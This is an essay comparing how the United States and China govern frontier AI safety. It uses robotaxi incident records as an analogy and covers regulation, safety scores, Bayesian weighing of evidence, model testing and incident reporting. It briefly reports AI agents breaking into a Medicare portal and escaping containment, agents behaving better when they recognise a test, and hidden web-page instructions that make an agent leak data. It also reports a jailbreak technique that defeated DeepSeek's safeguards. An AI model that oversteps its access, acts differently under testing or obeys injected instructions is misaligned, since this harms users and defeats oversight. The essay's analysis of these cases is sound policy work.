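In China, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public generally has to pass a security assessment and register the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment relies heavily on test questions. Under the national standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These questions mostly concern content, such as politics, discrimination and privacy. They don't test whether an agent would break into a computer to finish a task. Registration also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI agent in the Medicare case.

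China's incident reporting rules come mainly from cybersecurity law. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, also covered a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law and a standard for AI emergencies. The reporting deadlines are much shorter than California's, but the reports go to officials. A model that deceived its developers without damaging a network might not count as an incident.

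Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments. An industry body organised the first set in December 2024, and a slightly expanded version followed in 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called China's "self-described counterpart" to other countries' AI safety institutes. DeepSeek did not join the second round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories of the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though compliance was also uneven elsewhere.

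Some Chinese developers publish safety results. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated its R1 model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as an older OpenAI model's, and better with a separate filter. The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The state-affiliated institute CAICT runs voluntary safety evaluations and, according to *ChinAI #351*, invited companies to register for a new round in 2026.

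Practice may have improved since the middle of the year. The September and October headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the cyberattack abilities of Kimi, another Chinese model. Each of these changes could be substantial or minor.

Chinese institutions also publish unwelcome findings about AI, despite the silence over Wuhan. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In March 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team publicly warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw, an open-source agent, leak data. The Ministry of State Security then issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about it, according to *AI Safety in China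 #26*. OpenClaw came from outside China, though, so warning people about it was easier than explaining a failure at Baidu.

In November, Chinese officials promised standards that would cover AI safety from development to deployment, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable. A standards body has been more specific about agents, proposing eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, on subjects such as security testing and how agents work together (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

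### Grading both countries

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, had seven experts grade nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. A score of 4.0 is an A.

| Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 |
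| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

The five American developers have an average score of 1.78, and the three Chinese developers average 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is about twice the gap between the two averages, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. A developer's nationality therefore helps somewhat in predicting its score, but much less than knowing which company it is.

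None of the three Chinese developers had published a safety framework or whistleblower policy. The reviewers thought these developers' scores mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. However, the institute relied mainly on public information and acknowledged that it often couldn't tell poor transparency from poor practice. If DeepSeek does careful safety work but doesn't publish it, the index would give it a low score. The institute also warned that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

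Concordia AI partly avoids this problem by testing models from both countries itself. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In an August update, it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### From cars to models

There are reasons to think that a country's robotaxi record is also evidence about how it handles AI safety. The same political institutions govern both industries. If officials in Wuhan can withhold the cause of a traffic jam for eight months, officials in Beijing can presumably withhold information about a failure at a leading AI developer. Companies in both industries also benefit from launching first. Hello tried to enter the robotaxi business in months, and AI developers are under at least as much pressure to release new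 models.

Some companies and people also work on both robotaxis and frontier AI. Alphabet owns Waymo and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk leads Tesla and xAI. Waymo discloses far more about its crashes than Tesla does, and Google DeepMind scored about three times as high as xAI on the safety index. We would expect this if safety habits spread between companies with the same owner or leader, but with only two pairs, the rankings would match half the time by chance. Baidu, which runs Apollo Go and develops the Ernie language models, would be the obvious Chinese test, but the index doesn't include it. The index does include DeepSeek and Z.ai, but neither has robotaxis.

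The case against using robotaxi evidence to judge frontier AI safety claims is stronger. In China, transport and industry officials supervise robotaxis, while the internet regulator leads on language models. In the United States, NHTSA does not supervise OpenAI. Even within Alphabet, the engineers who work on robotaxis are mostly not the ones who work on frontier AI.

Robotaxi and frontier AI failures differ even more in how visible they are. When 100 cars stopped on Wuhan's roads, passengers and passers-by knew before any official did. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal without the victim or, apparently, OpenAI noticing for weeks. Robotaxi companies are candid partly because somebody is usually filming, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how an AI developer handles a failure that only its own staff can find.

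National security also gives AI developers a legitimate reason to withhold information, one that taxi companies rarely have. A detailed account of how a model broke into a server could help someone repeat the attack. Governments also treat the models as strategic assets. Concordia AI's October headlines include new Chinese export controls on AI, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

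That order is also a reminder that the robotaxi patterns don't transfer neatly.

| Pattern with robotaxis | Frontier models |
|---|---|
| The US publishes incidents, while China leaves them with officials | Partly holds: American developers publish more, but California keeps incident reports confidential |
| Chinese officials stop services faster and more broadly | Doubtful: the Commerce Department needed only days to halt Fable 5 |
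| Companies within a country differ widely | Holds, at least in the US |
| Outsiders can check American claims more easily | Partly reversed: anyone can download and test many Chinese models |

### How much should the robotaxi record move an opinion?

Suppose an American official is considering a Chinese developer's claim that its agent won't break into other people's computers during ordinary work. The official starts out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false. (A Chinese official could do the same exercise with an American claim.)

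Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change this view. The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Odds of *x* to 1 are a probability of *x*/(1 + *x*), so odds of 1 to 1 are a 50% probability.

In this example, confidence in the claim about the agent starts at 50%, or even odds. If the country's robotaxi companies handle an accident well, and the chance of seeing this is 60% when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, the ratio is 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 1, and confidence rises to 60%. If an independent laboratory instead tests the agent and finds no break-ins, and a safe agent would pass 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, the ratio is 9 and confidence rises from 50% to 90%.

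| Starting confidence | After the robotaxi evidence (ratio 1.5) | After the independent test (ratio 9) | After both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 69% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 93% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% | 98% |

These ratios are unmeasured assumptions, chosen to illustrate weak and strong evidence. A ratio of 1 would leave confidence unchanged, so someone who sees almost no connection between taxis and language models should use a ratio closer to 1. Bad conduct lowers confidence. If the silence over Wuhan is one and a half times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, confidence falls from 50% to 40%.

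On these figures, it would take six independent pieces of robotaxi evidence to outweigh one good test. But six incidents wouldn't all be independent, because the same companies, laws and officials would have shaped several of them. Counting the Wuhan incident twice, once for Baidu's silence and once for the city's, would overstate its value as evidence.

An independent test can also lose value if the developer runs it, repeats it up to five times and publishes only a pass. If the results are independent of one another, an unsafe agent has a 41% chance of passing at least once, while a safe one almost certainly will. A safe agent is then only about 2.4 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, down from 9 times, and a published pass raises confidence that the agent is safe only to 71%. The same test is much more informative if an outsider controls how many times it runs and can publish failures.

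An agent may also behave better because it recognises a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to do something similar by detecting emissions tests and polluting less during them. A test that looks like ordinary work therefore provides better evidence than one that is obviously a test.

### How each side sees the other

American analysts disagree about whether Chinese safety claims deserve much attention. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that Washington should combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security. The China Media Project (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks, but argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese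 companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For example, a model could pass China's registration tests by avoiding forbidden political subjects, which would not reassure a foreign government worried about cyberattacks.

Other sources are more hopeful. Former American officials told Chow (2026) that talks would give Washington useful information about China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) thinks China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary.

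Chinese suspicion is often about American motives. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after several American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". (President Trump also attacked efforts to constrain AI, calling them a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China.) *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. To someone who shares that suspicion, an American developer's warning about its own model might be sincere or might be an argument for restricting Chinese rivals.

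Chinese researchers also question how open developers are. A commentary from Fudan University noted that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 as major developers disclosed less about training data and model size. Many of those developers are American, so a Chinese reader could reasonably see the United States as becoming more secretive while demanding openness from China.

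Contact between specialists continues despite this. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief its staff. A month earlier, the two governments had proposed a notification system for AI incidents despite what Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, call a trust deficit. Thorbecke argues that such contacts can succeed without trust, as long as each side sees enough of the other's fears, and its response to them, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

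### Testing the other side's models

Testing a model directly requires the least trust in its developer, and Chinese companies have made this unusually easy. *Red Lines* counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable systems and notes that they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models this way. When it used a common technique for defeating safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

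Those models are now old, but anyone who doubts the result, including a Chinese reader who distrusts an American government laboratory, can download the model and repeat the test. Developers of the leading American models keep the weights private and don't officially serve users in China, so Chinese laboratories can't check those models the same way and depend much more on what the companies publish or permit.

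Even with open weights, a tester can't see a company's unreleased models or how it supervises agents on its own computers, where many of OpenAI's incidents began. Checking those requires access inside the company, like METR's at Anthropic. Neither government is likely to let the other's experts in, but each might give some weight to a report from assessors who can publish without the developer's approval. Rivals could also test each other. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*. An American and a Chinese company will find such an agreement harder to arrange than two American companies did.

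Shared test methods would make results from one country useful in the other. The chair of China's AI safety standards group has called for exploring mutual recognition of evaluation results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. China has also worked with other countries on a guideline for generative AI risks such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) described it as the first international standards proposal of its kind. The UN driving regulation shows that countries can agree on requirements without accepting each other's approvals, so a smaller first step would be sensible. An American and a Chinese laboratory could separately test the same open-weight model and compare their results. If the results differed, the laboratories would learn that their methods differ before any dispute arose over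 a company's honesty.

### Incident records and whistleblowers

Public incident records need common definitions, as robotaxi crash counts do. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents to include near misses, which NHTSA declined to collect from robotaxi companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what a report should contain and what records developers should keep for investigators. A log of the commands an agent ran would let an outsider check the company's account, much as a crash recorder does for a car.

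Independent records of AI failures already exist, but they depend on what becomes public. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is an entry in an international monitor that draws on press coverage, so an agent failure that no journalist hears about won't appear there.

AI incident counts also lack an equivalent of mileage. If OpenAI's 19 published incidents came from, say, two billion runs, that would be about one per 100 million. That rate could understate the risk, because most of those runs may have given the agent no opportunity to do damage. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent had internet access or could change a live system. Developers in both countries could publish that number without revealing how their models work.

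Employees can reveal information missing from all of these records. Before Cruise met regulators, more than 100 people at the company knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and any of them could have told an official. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publish whistleblower policies, but it also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

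An AI company employee in Hangzhou can't safely report a concern to American officials, and one in San Francisco would be unwise to report one to Chinese officials, so each government has to rely on the other's domestic reporting channels. Both governments could publish how many reports they receive from AI companies' staff each year, how many they investigate and how many lead to a change. A channel that never received a report would be suspect, as would a robotaxi company that never admitted a fault.
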